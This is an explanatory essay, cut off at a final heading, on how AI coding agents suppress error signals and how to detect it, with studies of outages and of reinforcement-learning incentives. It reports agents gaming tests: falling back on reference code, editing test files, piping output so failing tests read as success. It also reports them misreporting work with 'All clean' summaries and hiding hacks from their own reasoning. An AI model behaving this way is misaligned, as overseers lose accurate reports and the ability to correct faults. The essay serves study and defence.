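# Error suppression by AI agents and how to detect it

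## What an error signal is and how it gets lost

Error suppression is any act, deliberate or not, that stops the signal of a software error from reaching someone who could act on it. Usually, a piece of code catches the error and continues with a made-up value. Human programmers write such code too, but coding agents now do a growing share of programming. These are language models that read and edit files, run commands and work through a programming task with little supervision. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an analysis of 8,600 real working sessions, describes their share of production code as already large. An agent's overseer, the person or system that judges its work and can correct it, can correct only the problems it knows about.

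### Fault, error and failure

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, words that most people use more or less interchangeably. A fault is the root cause of a problem, such as a bug, a hardware defect or a wrong setting. An error is abnormal behaviour that a fault produces inside a program. A failure is a malfunction that users or operators notice. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) used these definitions in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* to trace how breakdowns in large data systems came about.

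The last definition counts a malfunction as a failure only if somebody notices it, so a malfunction that is successfully suppressed would not count. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) instead defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service, whether or not anybody recognises the departure. A workable compromise is to count the malfunctions that people notice and those they would recognise if somebody told them. For example, a shop that starts giving away goods by mistake on Tuesday has failed from Tuesday, even if the owner finds out on Friday.

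Faults do not always lead to errors, nor errors to failures. Suppose a programmer misspells the name of a table in a database query. The misspelling is a fault, and it lies dormant until the query runs and the database rejects it, which is an error. If the program handles the error well, the customer may see nothing worse than a short delay or an apology. If it handles the error badly, the customer gets a wrong bill. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the outside of the system, and error-handling code is a large part of the reason.

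### What happens to an error inside a program

An error signal is anything that indicates an error. Inside a program, it is usually an error code or an exception. An error code is a special value that a function returns to show that it failed, such as −1 from a function that should have opened a file. The calling code has to check for this value, and programmers can easily forget to write the check. An exception is harder to overlook because it interrupts the program's normal flow. The function stops, and control jumps to the nearest handler, the code that runs when that kind of error occurs.

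That handler may be in a different function from the error. *Errors and Exceptions*, a chapter of the official Python tutorial, shows a handler catching a division by zero that happened inside another function, and explains that handlers also catch exceptions from functions called indirectly. An exception can therefore pass through many layers of a program before anything catches it. If nothing does, the program halts and Python prints the exception's type, some detail about the cause, and a traceback, which lists the lines of code that led to the error. This output looks alarming, but it is very useful to the person who has to find the fault.

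Once a handler has caught an error, it can repair it, for example by reconnecting to a database and rerunning the query, so that the program gets the genuine result. It can also pass the error on, by raising the same exception again or a clearer one, to code or people better placed to decide what to do. If it does neither, it has swallowed the error. Writing a line to a log file does not count as passing the error on if nobody acts on the log. Yuan and colleagues likewise treat an empty handler and a handler that only prints a log line as the same defect.

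### A price lookup that returns zero

Consider an online shop whose checkout calls a function to find the price of an item. Here is a version that swallows errors:

```python
def get_price(db, item_id):
    try:
        return db.query_value("SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?", item_id)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Could not get the price; returning 0")
        return 0
```

And here is one that raises them:

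```python
class PriceUnavailable(Exception):
    pass

def get_price(db, item_id):
    try:
        return db.query_value("SELECT price FROM items WHERE id = ?", item_id)
    except Exception as err:
        raise PriceUnavailable(item_id) from err
```

Both versions run the same query and catch the same errors. They differ only in how the handler responds. The words `from err` attach the original exception to the new one as its cause.

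| What happened | Version that returns 0 | Version that raises |
|---|---|---|
| The item costs 25 | 25 | 25 |
| The item is free | 0 | 0 |
| The connection to the database dropped | 0 | `PriceUnavailable`, with the connection error attached |
| The query misspells the table's name | 0 | `PriceUnavailable`, with the database's error message attached |

The version that returns 0 always gives the checkout a number. A 0 looks the same whether the item is free, the connection dropped or the code has a bug, so the checkout multiplies it by the quantity and charges the customer nothing. The log contains a warning, but the checkout doesn't read the log, and perhaps no person does either.

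The misspelled table name is worse than a dropped connection, which is intermittent. The misspelling makes every price zero from the first day, and the checkout still appears to work. Whoever wrote `except Exception` probably had lost connections in mind, but the same line also catches the programmer's own typing mistake. A handler meant for one kind of error that also catches others is an over-catch, and it can hide the faults a developer would most like to hear about early.

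In the version that raises an exception, any number the checkout receives came from the database, and an exception means no price is available. The checkout still can't detect a wrong price in the table, such as 25 typed for 250. The exception also doesn't determine what should happen next. The checkout might retry, refuse the order, or use a fallback, which is a substitute value or action for when the intended one fails. A fallback is sometimes the right choice, but the checkout can select among these responses only if it is notified that the lookup failed.

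Tests may not expose the difference. A unit test runs one small part of a program, often a single function, and compares the result with what it should be. If a unit test checks only that `get_price` returns a number, the version that returns 0 will pass despite the misspelled table name, and the version that raises an error will fail. This matters when developers train agents. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning, a training program runs the agent through many tasks, scores the results and uses the scores to update the model. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, training may favour the handler that returns 0.

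An overseer can look for such a handler with a static check, which inspects code without running it, or a runtime check, which observes the code as it runs. A simple static check would flag every handler that catches all exceptions and returns a constant. For a runtime check, the overseer could disconnect the database, call `get_price`, and see whether it raises an exception or returns zero.

### Three places where a signal can disappear

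The price lookup loses its error signal in the code that an agent delivers. Signals also get lost in the commands and tests an agent runs while it works, and in the report it writes when it finishes.

The plainest way for delivered code to lose an error signal is to swallow an exception, but a fallback can hide a failure more subtly. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke describes having an agent build a system to group the pages of a wiki by topic. The sensible tool was the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters in a network. He writes that an agent will usually add a simpler path for when the algorithm fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. The wiki then shows groups of pages whether or not the algorithm works, and the owner may not know if it ever has. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, lists such undisclosed degradation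 alongside silent exception handling, over-broad handlers and optimistic return values. Any of these can remain in the code long after the agent has finished, until something goes wrong in use.

**In the commands and tests.** A language model by itself only produces text. The software that runs its commands and returns the results is called the harness. Claude Code is one example, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The main error signal at this level is the exit status, a number from 0 to 255 that every command returns when it ends. According to GNU's *Exit Status*, part of the manual for the Bash command shell, zero means success and any other number means failure, so different numbers can indicate different kinds of failure. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for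 Coding Agents* (2026) returns the exit status to the model unaltered and marks every non-zero status as an error so that the model will not miss it.

The marking is only as good as the number. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, gave two Claude models bugs to fix in real open-source projects whose instructions for agents had fallen out of date. In one project, pyflow, the instructions named a test folder that no longer existed. When an agent ran the documented command, the test runner pytest found no tests and ended with an error. But the agents had not run the command on its own. They had added something like this:

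```
pytest tests/ifds | tail -5
```

The vertical bar sends pytest's output to `tail`, which shows only the last few lines. GNU's *Pipelines* explains that a pipeline's exit status is that of its last command, unless the `pipefail` option is on. Here the last command was `tail`, which succeeded, so the shell reported success.

Of the 80 runs with the outdated instruction, 64 included at least one such call that tested nothing, and Claude Code marked none of those calls as an error. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests. The output still mentioned the missing folder unless the agent suppressed it, as Claude Haiku 5.5 often did by adding `2>/dev/null`, which discards a command's error messages. Nearly all the agents that hit the missing folder still ran real tests within a few steps, and 79 of the 80 runs fixed the bug. In most cases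 the agents had a readable error message, and working tests were nearby. An agent with neither would have had only the exit code of zero to go on.

An error signal can get lost in the agent's final report. Developers who hand over a long task often read only a summary and never look at the individual steps. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) observes that the report then becomes the main account of what the agent changed and established. In one of the paper's cases, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for mistakes and untidy formatting, and kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left only a statement that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." The statement showed that a check had taken place, but not what it had found. A later run found a formatting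 error and showed that Biome can print the same line alongside a list of problems.

An agent can also receive an error signal and not report it. In the pyflow experiment, 78 runs encountered the missing test folder, and only 20 of the final reports mentioned it. The bug was fixed, but the project's maintainers were left with an instruction that would cause the next agent the same problem.

### Suppression without intent

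An agent can lose an error signal without meaning to deceive anyone. The agents in the pyflow experiment presumably used `tail` to keep the output short, as human programmers do every day. If an agent took the resulting exit status of zero to mean that the tests had passed, and reported this, it would be making an honest mistake, but its overseer would still be misinformed.

Under the scoring rules in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a language model judges whether a user who read only the agent's prose would form a false picture of the work when the agent had the true one in its own records. One category is the "unsurfaced error", in which a command's output shows a failure, timeout or non-zero exit status, and the agent's summary omits it while claiming success. The rules excuse an agent that plainly lacked the means to report accurately. Evidence of intent plays no part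 in this basic judgment, but it is one of several things that can then make a case severe.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that the models he used often oversold their work and played down problems. He speculates that this comes from learned habits and something like motivated reasoning, and doubts that deliberate sabotage explains it. His evidence is mostly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on unusually difficult tasks. The cause matters to anyone who trains these models, because a habit and a plan may call for different remedies. Knowing it doesn't help an overseer whose only account of the work is "All clean", because the report reads the same whether the agent misread a filtered line or left out an error it had seen.

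## What studies of outages found about mishandled errors

Most of what researchers know about the consequences of mishandled errors comes from software that people wrote. The strongest finding comes from Yuan and colleagues, who traced 198 failures of widely used data systems from the first fault to the moment users noticed. They concluded that incorrect error handling caused almost all of the worst failures. Swallowed errors caused only some of these, however, and the figures from other studies are smaller and more varied.

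### How the researchers chose the failures

All five systems in the study store or process data across many machines. Cassandra and HBase are databases, HDFS is a file system, Hadoop MapReduce runs large computations, and Redis keeps data in memory for quick access. The machines together form a cluster, and each machine is a node. Designers expect nodes to break, so the systems keep spare copies of the data, and in the four that depend on a master node, another node takes over if the master fails.

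The researchers took tickets from each project's public bug database, keeping only those dated 2010 or later with a priority of "Major" or higher. They dropped tickets whose reporter was also assigned the fix, to exclude problems that developers had met only in testing. They then randomly picked about 40 of the remaining tickets per system. Two people separately examined the logs, discussion, code and repair for each failure before agreeing on a classification. The team also reproduced 73 of the failures.

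Yuan and colleagues called 48 of the 198 failures catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system. In these failures, the whole cluster stopped, hung, or lost all or most of its users' data. In 44 of the 48 (92%), the program received an explicit signal of an error that need not have been fatal and handled it wrongly. Wrong error handling played a part in only 25% of the other 150 failures.

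Those percentages imply that about 82 of the 198 failures involved wrong error handling, and that just over half of the 82 became catastrophic. Only four of the remaining 116 or so did. In three of the four, a server mistakenly sent fatal exceptions to all its clients, which correctly shut down. In the other, a bug disabled the caching of network addresses and slowed the system down massively.

In the catastrophic failures, programmers had anticipated the possibility of an error and checked for it in every case but one, which was in Redis. The systems also logged the errors that their handlers ignored, again with one exception in Redis. But an operator could easily miss the message that mattered, because the median failure printed 824 log messages even when the researchers reproduced it with the smallest setup and workload that would trigger it.

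### What was wrong with the handlers

The published percentages correspond to small numbers of failures, which the right-hand column works out.

| What went wrong | Share of the 48 | Number, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% | 12 |
| The handler caught too many kinds of error and stopped the whole system | 8% | 4 |
| The programmer had left a "TODO" in the handler | 2% | 1 |
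| The handler had a system-specific mistake that would show up whenever it ran | 23% | 11 |
| The handler had a complex bug, usually because nobody had foreseen the situation | 34% | 16 |
| Error handling was not to blame | 8% | 4 |

A reviewer can spot an empty handler, a "TODO", or a broad handler that stops everything without knowing the system. Yuan and colleagues built a simple static checker, Aspirator, to look for these trivial mistakes. System-specific mistakes are harder to see by reading the code, but any test that ran the handler would have exposed them. In one case, HBase responded to a rare exception by shutting down the entire cluster, and apparently nobody had ever tested that response. Together, the trivial and system-specific mistakes account for 58% of the catastrophic failures, and the researchers think these failures could easily have been prevented by catching the mistakes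 in advance.

One of the complex bugs involved an error report that was delivered correctly but was false. A single HDFS client had faulty memory, so almost every piece of data it read looked corrupt. The client reported this to the node that keeps track of the data, which accepted the reports without checking them and marked one good copy after another as corrupt. Eventually no valid copies remained, and every client lost access to the data.

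### Three small errors that became outages

HBase stores a table in pieces called regions, and splits a region when it grows past a certain size. In one failure, an unreliable file system caused an exception during a split, after HBase had removed the old region's entry from an internal index but before it had created the new regions. The handler only wrote "split failed" to the log. HBase then had no record of the old region or its replacements, and the user lost data. The developers fixed the handler by making it retry the split.

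An HDFS cluster has many datanodes, which hold the data, and a namenode, which keeps track of where it is. Each datanode has to register with the namenode. The code looked essentially like this:

```java
try {
    namenode.registerDatanode();
} catch (Throwable t) {
    System.exit(-1);
}
```

`Throwable` is the broadest category of exception in Java, and `System.exit` stops the program. The programmers meant a datanode to stop only if its software version was incompatible with the namenode's. But a brief glitch in the namenode caused a different exception, which the same handler also caught, and every datanode in the cluster shut down. The developers added a separate handler that retries after a glitch, but kept the broad one for everything else. Yuan and colleagues still consider this bad practice, because a later code change might introduce another harmless exception that stops the cluster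 again.

The "TODO" was in MapReduce. When one of its components, the Resource Manager, occasionally restarts, the programs managing individual jobs receive an error. Their handler logged that the program was shutting down, but had only the comment "TODO" where the shutdown code should have been. The jobs hung, though anyone relying on the log would have believed that the programs had already stopped. The user who reported the problem described logging in to all 4,000 nodes of a cluster to kill the leftover programs by hand.

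Programmers left handlers like this for various reasons. Some thought the error impossible. Yuan and colleagues found an empty handler in HBase with the comment "Will never happen", but a large enough number could cause the exception. Others didn't understand the exception, or had a deadline. The researchers also found five empty handlers in Aspirator's own code, which they had added only to make it compile. Java's compiler rejects a program that neither catches nor declares certain exceptions, but it accepts an empty handler. The engineer and columnist George Neville-Neil, writing as KV, argued in 2017 that programmers will find a way around whatever a tool forces on them. A rule that every error must have a handler may therefore produce many handlers that do nothing.

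### How far the 92% can be stretched

The 92% does not measure how likely a badly handled error, such as one caught by an empty handler, is to cause an outage, because Yuan and colleagues started with failures and looked back at their causes. If a handler worked properly, or ignored an error that turned out not to matter, nobody filed a ticket, so the case could not be sampled. They acknowledge that this skews their findings. HDFS alone contained 2,652 blocks of exception-handling code, and the sample includes nine catastrophic HDFS failures.

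The design of the systems also raises the figure. All five can survive the loss of a node, so a broken disk or a crashed machine rarely stops the whole cluster unless the recovery code fails too. To some extent, then, a catastrophe in such a system is bound to involve bad error handling. A small shop that runs on one server with one disk can go offline because its disk fails, however good its error handling is. The percentage for such shops would presumably be much lower.

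Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, since 44 cases out of 48 gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 97%. However, HBase accounts for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures and Cassandra for only two. Yuan and colleagues observe that Cassandra's developers were unusually careful with exceptions and mostly passed them up to code near the top of the program, which fits their argument. But Cassandra also has no master node whose loss could bring down the rest, which might explain its low count too, and five systems are too few to separate the two explanations. The failures all predate the paper's publication in 2014 and come from infrastructure software, which is quite different from the web applications and scripts that many people now ask agents to write.

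"Wrong handling" includes overreacting to errors as well as suppressing them. The handler that stopped every datanode, for example, treated a minor error as fatal. The 12 failures where the handler ignored the error and the one with the "TODO" clearly involved swallowing, which makes 13 of 48, or 27%. Some of the system-specific and complex bugs may also have involved it, but in the two examples above the handler overreacted. Quoting the 92% as the share of disasters due to suppressed errors therefore overstates that share by a factor of up to about three.

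Twenty-seven per cent is still a large share for such a simple mistake. The crudest remedy would be to make programs stop at every error, but the HDFS datanodes did that, and their case is a warning against it.

### Other studies of bugs and incidents

The earliest comparable figures come from *Software defects and their impact on system availability* (Sullivan and Chillarege, 1991), which studied defects reported between 1986 and 1989 in MVS, an IBM mainframe operating system. According to Yuan and colleagues' summary, incorrect error recovery caused 21% of the failures and 36% of the high-impact ones. The equivalent figures for the five data systems are about 41% and 92%. In both studies, error handling caused a larger share of serious failures than of all failures, but the difference was much smaller for MVS. One possible reason is that MVS had another major source of serious failures,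 defects that overwrote a program's memory. Java, the language of four of the five data systems, prevents most defects of that kind.

For *Understanding Exception-Related Bugs in Large-Scale Cloud Systems* (2019), Chen, Dou and colleagues searched the bug databases of six systems and found 4,802 fixed bugs that mentioned exceptions. They narrowed these to 1,561 with a full stack trace (Java's equivalent of Python's traceback) and a traceable repair, then read the reports by hand and kept 210 in which programmers had misused exceptions. Developers had rated 82% of the 210 as "Major" or worse. By the researchers' count, 74% affected the system's availability or integrity, but that appears to include 51 bugs whose only symptom was that some operation failed. The remaining bugs in that count, half of the 210, brought down a node, lost or endangered data, or made the system hang or slow down.

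The most common cause, at 41%, was a handler that treated different exceptions alike when they needed different responses. In another 17%, no code reacted to the exception at all. These results agree with the Toronto study that exception handling is a source of serious bugs, but four of the six systems were also in that study, so the two findings are not fully independent. Chen, Dou and colleagues also did not compare exception bugs with other bugs, which might be just as serious. Their method was especially likely to miss swallowed errors, because it required a stack trace and a handler that discards an exception often leaves none.

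One repair they describe shows how hard it can be to define good error handling. When HBase copies data to another cluster, it gets the names of the servers there from a coordination service. If the service was unreachable, the handler returned an empty value that the calling code could not process, and the thread crashed. The developers changed the handler to return an empty list instead, and Chen, Dou and colleagues treat this as correct because the caller can process it. The change stopped the crash, but an empty list, like the price of 0 in the shop's checkout, could be a genuine answer or the result of a failed lookup. Unless some other code detects the difference, the repair hides an error that used to be visible.

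De Pádua and Shang (2018), in *Studying the Relationship between Exception Handling Practices and Post-release Defects*, avoided sampling only failures by starting from the code. They took one release each of Hadoop, the database library Hibernate and Umbraco, a system for managing websites. In every source file that contained a handler, they counted occurrences of 17 "anti-patterns", practices that earlier researchers had condemned. They then used logistic regression, a statistical method for modelling yes-or-no outcomes, to test whether the anti-patterns helped to explain which files had defects after release. The models accounted for each file's size, complexity and change history, and the number of people who had worked on it.

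Most of the anti-patterns had no statistically significant relationship with defects. Four did, but most of their effects were small. When "dummy handlers", which handle an error in name only, were 10% more common than average, the modelled probability of a defect rose by 2.9% in Umbraco and 0.8% in Hibernate. In Hadoop, files where handlers more often logged an exception also had slightly more defects. A 10% increase in the measures of past changes and authorship had a larger effect in Hadoop, 7%. Over-broad handlers had a larger effect in Umbraco, 10.5%, but they correlated so closely with the number and size of handlers in a file that the model could not separate their effects.

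Some of the results bear on the choice between the two versions of `get_price`. In Hibernate, files that more often wrapped an exception in a clearer one and raised it again, as the version with `PriceUnavailable` does, had fewer defects. But in Hadoop, files whose handlers named specific exceptions, as Yuan and colleagues recommend, had more defects. Perhaps programmers write specific handlers where the most goes wrong. The study can't show whether this is the reason, because it only measured associations in existing code. It also counted every fixed defect equally, from a cosmetic bug to an outage, so a pattern that rarely causes trouble but is occasionally disastrous would look harmless in its models.

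*What bugs cause production cloud incidents?*, by Liu, Lu and colleagues, examined serious incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to Adrian Colyer's 2019 blog summary of the same title, software bugs caused 112 serious incidents between March and September 2018, about 40% of the total. Of the 112, 31% (roughly 35) involved detecting or handling faults. In 43% of those, a component reported an error that the rest of the system could not handle, for instance because nobody had written a handler. In 29%, a component hung and nothing detected it, and in 17%, data became corrupt without any warning and users received wrong results.

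Of the handlers that contributed to an incident, 35% ignored an error report, 35% over-reacted, and 30% had bugs, such as endless loops. Even if these percentages apply to all of the roughly 35 incidents that involved handlers, handlers that ignored errors contributed to only about 12 of the 112 incidents, or 11%. This is far below the 92% for the open-source systems, but Liu and colleagues counted serious incidents in general, many of which fell well short of a total outage. Microsoft also tests its services, partly by causing errors on purpose, which probably removes many bad handlers before release.

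Cloud providers' public reports hardly mention error handling. According to *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), Azure and Google Cloud attribute most of the outages they explain to configuration errors, but their reports gave no root cause in nearly 46% of cases. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a collection of 950 incident reports from five large cloud systems, lists categories such as configuration errors, resource exhaustion and software bugs, but none for error handling. These reports classify an outage by how it began, while a bad error handler more often determines how far it spreads.

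The Amazon outage of 2011, which Yuan and colleagues discuss, began when a configuration change sent heavy traffic onto a secondary network that could not carry it. Nodes started to fail, and others that could not find the space they needed kept searching instead of waiting. The extra traffic turned a local problem into an outage that took down about 70 websites. Investigators could reasonably classify this as either a configuration error or an error-handling failure. They could also classify outages in 2025 either way when a routine change led to an error that the code could not handle.

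### Wrong answers and silent failures

All of these studies examined failures that somebody had noticed, which seriously limits what they can show about suppressed errors. The symptoms that Yuan and colleagues recorded suggest how much this limitation might matter.

| Symptom | Failures | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected termination | 74 | 17 |
| Incorrect result | 44 | 1 |
| Data loss or potential data loss | 40 | 19 |
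| Hung system | 23 | 9 |
| Severe loss of speed | 12 | 2 |
| Leaked or exhausted resources | 5 | 0 |

Incorrect results were the second most common symptom, yet only one of the 44 counted as catastrophic. This is largely because the definition of catastrophic depends on whether users can access the system. A checkout that charges nothing for every item is still accessible, though it may well do its owner more harm than an outage. Incorrect results are also the least likely failures to reach a bug database, because a plausible wrong number is harder to notice than a crash.

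*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the services that run language models, makes the same argument for newer systems. In a silent failure, the service returns a success code and passes every health check, but may have dropped part of a conversation or substituted a cheaper model. *FailureAtlas* argues that silent failures are scarce in bug trackers and incident reports because most operators have no way to notice them. This is plausible, but hard to prove with a count because unnoticed failures go unrecorded.

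*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Among the serious ones, 14.5% were "invalid inference", in which the service ran but its output was bad. Customers or engineers, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The AI incidents also took longer to bring under control, averaging 1.12 units of time against 0.65 (the company would not publish the real durations). Part of the gap may be because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But many of the monitors were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service, and it was often users who reported invalid output. A monitor that checks for crashes and slow responses won't detect a wrong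 answer if it arrives quickly and in the right format.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied silent failures directly in his own personal assistant, a system built on language models that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends him the results. Over eight weeks, he documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic indicator looked normal. The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them, and the system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none.

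In one incident, a function could not find a configuration file and ran without a filter for five days. It logged the fallback, but nobody read the log line, and the tests passed because whoever wrote them had made the same wrong assumption about the file's location. Wu attributes five of the 22 incidents mainly to swallowed or diluted errors. In another four, a language model treated an error message as ordinary content and made up a story from it. The assistant once saved an error page from a failed web request, and the model reading it produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened.

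Wu's figures come from a single system with one user, and he and his AI assistant, Claude, classified the incidents themselves. He selected only silent failures, so the 22 incidents cannot show what share of all failures are silent. His list records how long each failure went unnoticed and who finally noticed it, which the older studies almost never do. It omits any failure that was still unnoticed when he finished.

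## Why an agent rewarded for apparent success would suppress errors

Developers also train coding agents on tests like the ones that missed nearly all of the silent failures in Wu's assistant. Such training could teach an agent to suppress errors, since the tests would still pass.

Many programmers suspect that this has already happened. Karpathy (2025), a prominent AI researcher, complained that language models were "mortally terrified of exceptions" and wrote that he didn't know what the labs were doing to them during reinforcement learning. His post offered no data, but experiments do show that training on weak tests teaches models to suppress error signals. It is less clear how much of the excessive exception catching in agents' everyday code comes from such training, because other causes would produce very similar code.

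### What the grader sees

For coding tasks, a program that runs tests usually scores each attempt. As with the price lookup, it detects every crash that the tests trigger, but it detects a wrong default only if someone wrote a test that checks for it.

Training can reinforce error suppression even if the agent doesn't understand that hiding errors raises its score. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The result is the attempt's "advantage", which determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from that attempt. If 15 of 16 attempts fail openly and score 0, while one hides its error and scores 1, that one has an advantage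 of about 3.9. On an easier task where half the attempts succeed honestly, each success has an advantage of only 1.

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in models trained to write fast code for graphics chips. Each task included a working reference version, and the model had to write a faster one. A correct program scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to the reference, and an incorrect one scored 0. Smaller models often cheated, sometimes by putting their failing code in a `try` block and falling back on the reference version. Such a program gives correct results at roughly the reference's speed, so it would score around 1.3 even if the new code never worked.

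Suppressing errors to appear successful is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model can't solve a task, the hacked attempts may be the only ones that score anything, so training reinforces them disproportionately. They switched to a more capable model, but it also found shortcuts, such as rewriting only the easy steps of a calculation and leaving the hard ones to PyTorch, the library used in the reference version. They then gave a score of zero to any program that used PyTorch's ready-made operations.

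### When hiding an error pays

Simple arithmetic shows when an agent gains by hiding an error. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the agent meets an error that it can't repair. Reporting the error earns r. Hiding it earns 1, the same as a success, if the grader doesn't notice. If the grader does notice, which happens with probability q, the agent loses c. On average, hiding earns

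(1 − q) × 1 − q × c = 1 − q(1 + c)

which is more than r whenever

q < (1 − r) / (1 + c)

| Reward for reporting (r) | Penalty if caught (c) | Hiding pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.1 |

The top row describes ordinary pass-or-fail scoring, in which an agent that reports failure scores zero, the same as an agent caught hiding it. Hiding failure therefore has a higher expected reward than reporting it unless the grader catches every case. The bottom row shows that if a grader catches only one hidden error in ten, the penalty must be about six times the reward for success to deter hiding, even when honest reports of failure earn partial credit.

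Agents can repair many errors. If an honest attempt at repair succeeds with probability p, and the agent reports the error when the repair fails, an honest agent earns p + (1 − p)r on average, which replaces r in the formula. Even when r and c are both zero, an agent that can repair nine errors in ten gains by hiding them only if q is below 0.1. The incentive to hide should therefore be strongest on tasks that are too hard for the agent. This fits what Baronio and colleagues saw in their smaller models, and Greenblatt's observation in the Redwood Research essay that misbehaviour is more common when he pushes AI systems near their limits.

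Raising r, the reward for reporting failure, is only a partial solution, because an agent may stop trying if r is high enough. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) ranks success above an explicit fallback and the fallback above an error, but finds that standard training methods can be brittle when used to teach this ranking.

### Scores that favour a wrong answer over a crash

Some published training schemes give a program more for running and producing a wrong answer than for crashing.

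| Scheme | Program crashes | Program runs but gives a wrong answer | Program passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) | −0.6 | −0.3 | 1 |
| *SecureCodeRL* (2026) | 0.2 | 0.6 if it passes no tests | 1 |
| Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF* | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 to 1.26, depending on speed |

Under any of these schemes, a model that can't solve a task gets a higher reward for catching the exception and printing something than for letting the program crash, even if the grader is certain to notice that the answer is wrong. With the 2023 scheme's numbers, for instance, r is −0.6 and c is 0.3, so hiding the error gives a higher expected reward whenever q is below 1.6 / 1.3, or about 1.23. Since q is a probability, it is always below that threshold.

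The designers had a sensible reason for these scores. Jing and colleagues explain that a weak model fails nearly every attempt at first, and if all failures score the same, it can't learn which ones came closest. Their model's share of correct, working programs rose from 11.1% to 54.6%, so it learned more than how to avoid crashing. But when Baronio and colleagues gave credit for code that merely compiled or ran, their model began producing code that compiled but was incorrect.

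Training on test results doesn't always make programs crash less. In *CodeRL* (2022), an early system of this kind, the trained model passed more tests, but its programs were more likely to contain runtime errors, partly because more of them compiled. Published scoring rules therefore give models an incentive to keep programs running no matter what, but they don't show that models have responded by suppressing errors.

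Developers can increase q by having the grader look beyond the test results. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes AI agents that grade solutions to the same task by comparing them, and can rank one above another even if both pass the tests. This grading used 12.7% of the computation for the larger model's reinforcement learning, or about $330,000 of a $2.6 million total. Such a grader helps only if it recognises a swallowed error. In a small exploratory comparison in *AIRA*, a language model audited three files and marked as passed 17 of the 22 checks that a static scanner had marked as failed. The scanner flags suspicious patterns rather than proven defects, so the model may have been right about some of them, but it marked every check as passed on two of the files.

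### What models learn from tests they can defeat

An agent can also tamper with the tests. Changing a failing test so that it passes hides the error without fixing the fault. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a system for training coding agents. Before its developers added defences, agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and read the project's version history, which can contain the solution, in 4.6% to 20.5%.

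The training system had a similar problem. If a project didn't build completely, the agent could receive a reward of zero, the same as for a bad solution. Like the shop's price of 0, this score could mean two things, and training could have punished an agent for a failure it didn't cause. The developers made the build stop at the first failure and report it explicitly.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studies how the behaviour develops under controlled conditions. The researchers trained four small open models on 1,461 hard programming problems and rewarded solutions that passed the tests. Known weaknesses in the test setup let a submission end or skip tests so that no failure appeared in the results. A stricter grader, which did not affect the reward, ran each solution separately and compared its answers with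 the correct ones. The researchers counted a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed tests and failed the stricter grader.

The models learned about the weaknesses either from their instructions or from synthetic documents in an earlier stage of training. All four models began hacking in both versions of the experiment. When the instructions described the tricks, the pass rate on the weak grader rose during training, while the rate on the strict one stayed near zero. Instructions that prohibited hacking delayed and reduced it, but didn't prevent it.

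Although nothing in the training rewarded concealment, the models often gave no hint of the hack in their reasoning, the text they write before an answer. In the version with synthetic documents, another language model checked whether this text admitted each confirmed hack. It judged that the two Qwen models hid the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases, and the Llama and Gemma models did so in nearly all.

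Hu and colleagues then showed the hacked code to agents that had not been through this training. After seeing ten examples from one of the Qwen models, all written for other tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted hacks in 85% of its attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 77%. The rate was 17% for Claude Opus 5 and below 1% for GPT-5.5. The Qwen model's trick looked like ordinary test configuration, which may be why other models copied it. No agent used a cruder trick from the Gemma model in more than 28% of its submissions. So an agent can pick up error suppression from code it sees, even if its own training never rewarded that trick.

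These experiments show that a model will learn to suppress failures if it knows how and the grader allows it. But Hu and colleagues deliberately created both conditions, and their models were much smaller than the ones most people use for coding. Tampering with tests is also more drastic than writing a handler that returns 0, and an agent could do one without tending to do the other.

### Five explanations for the same handler

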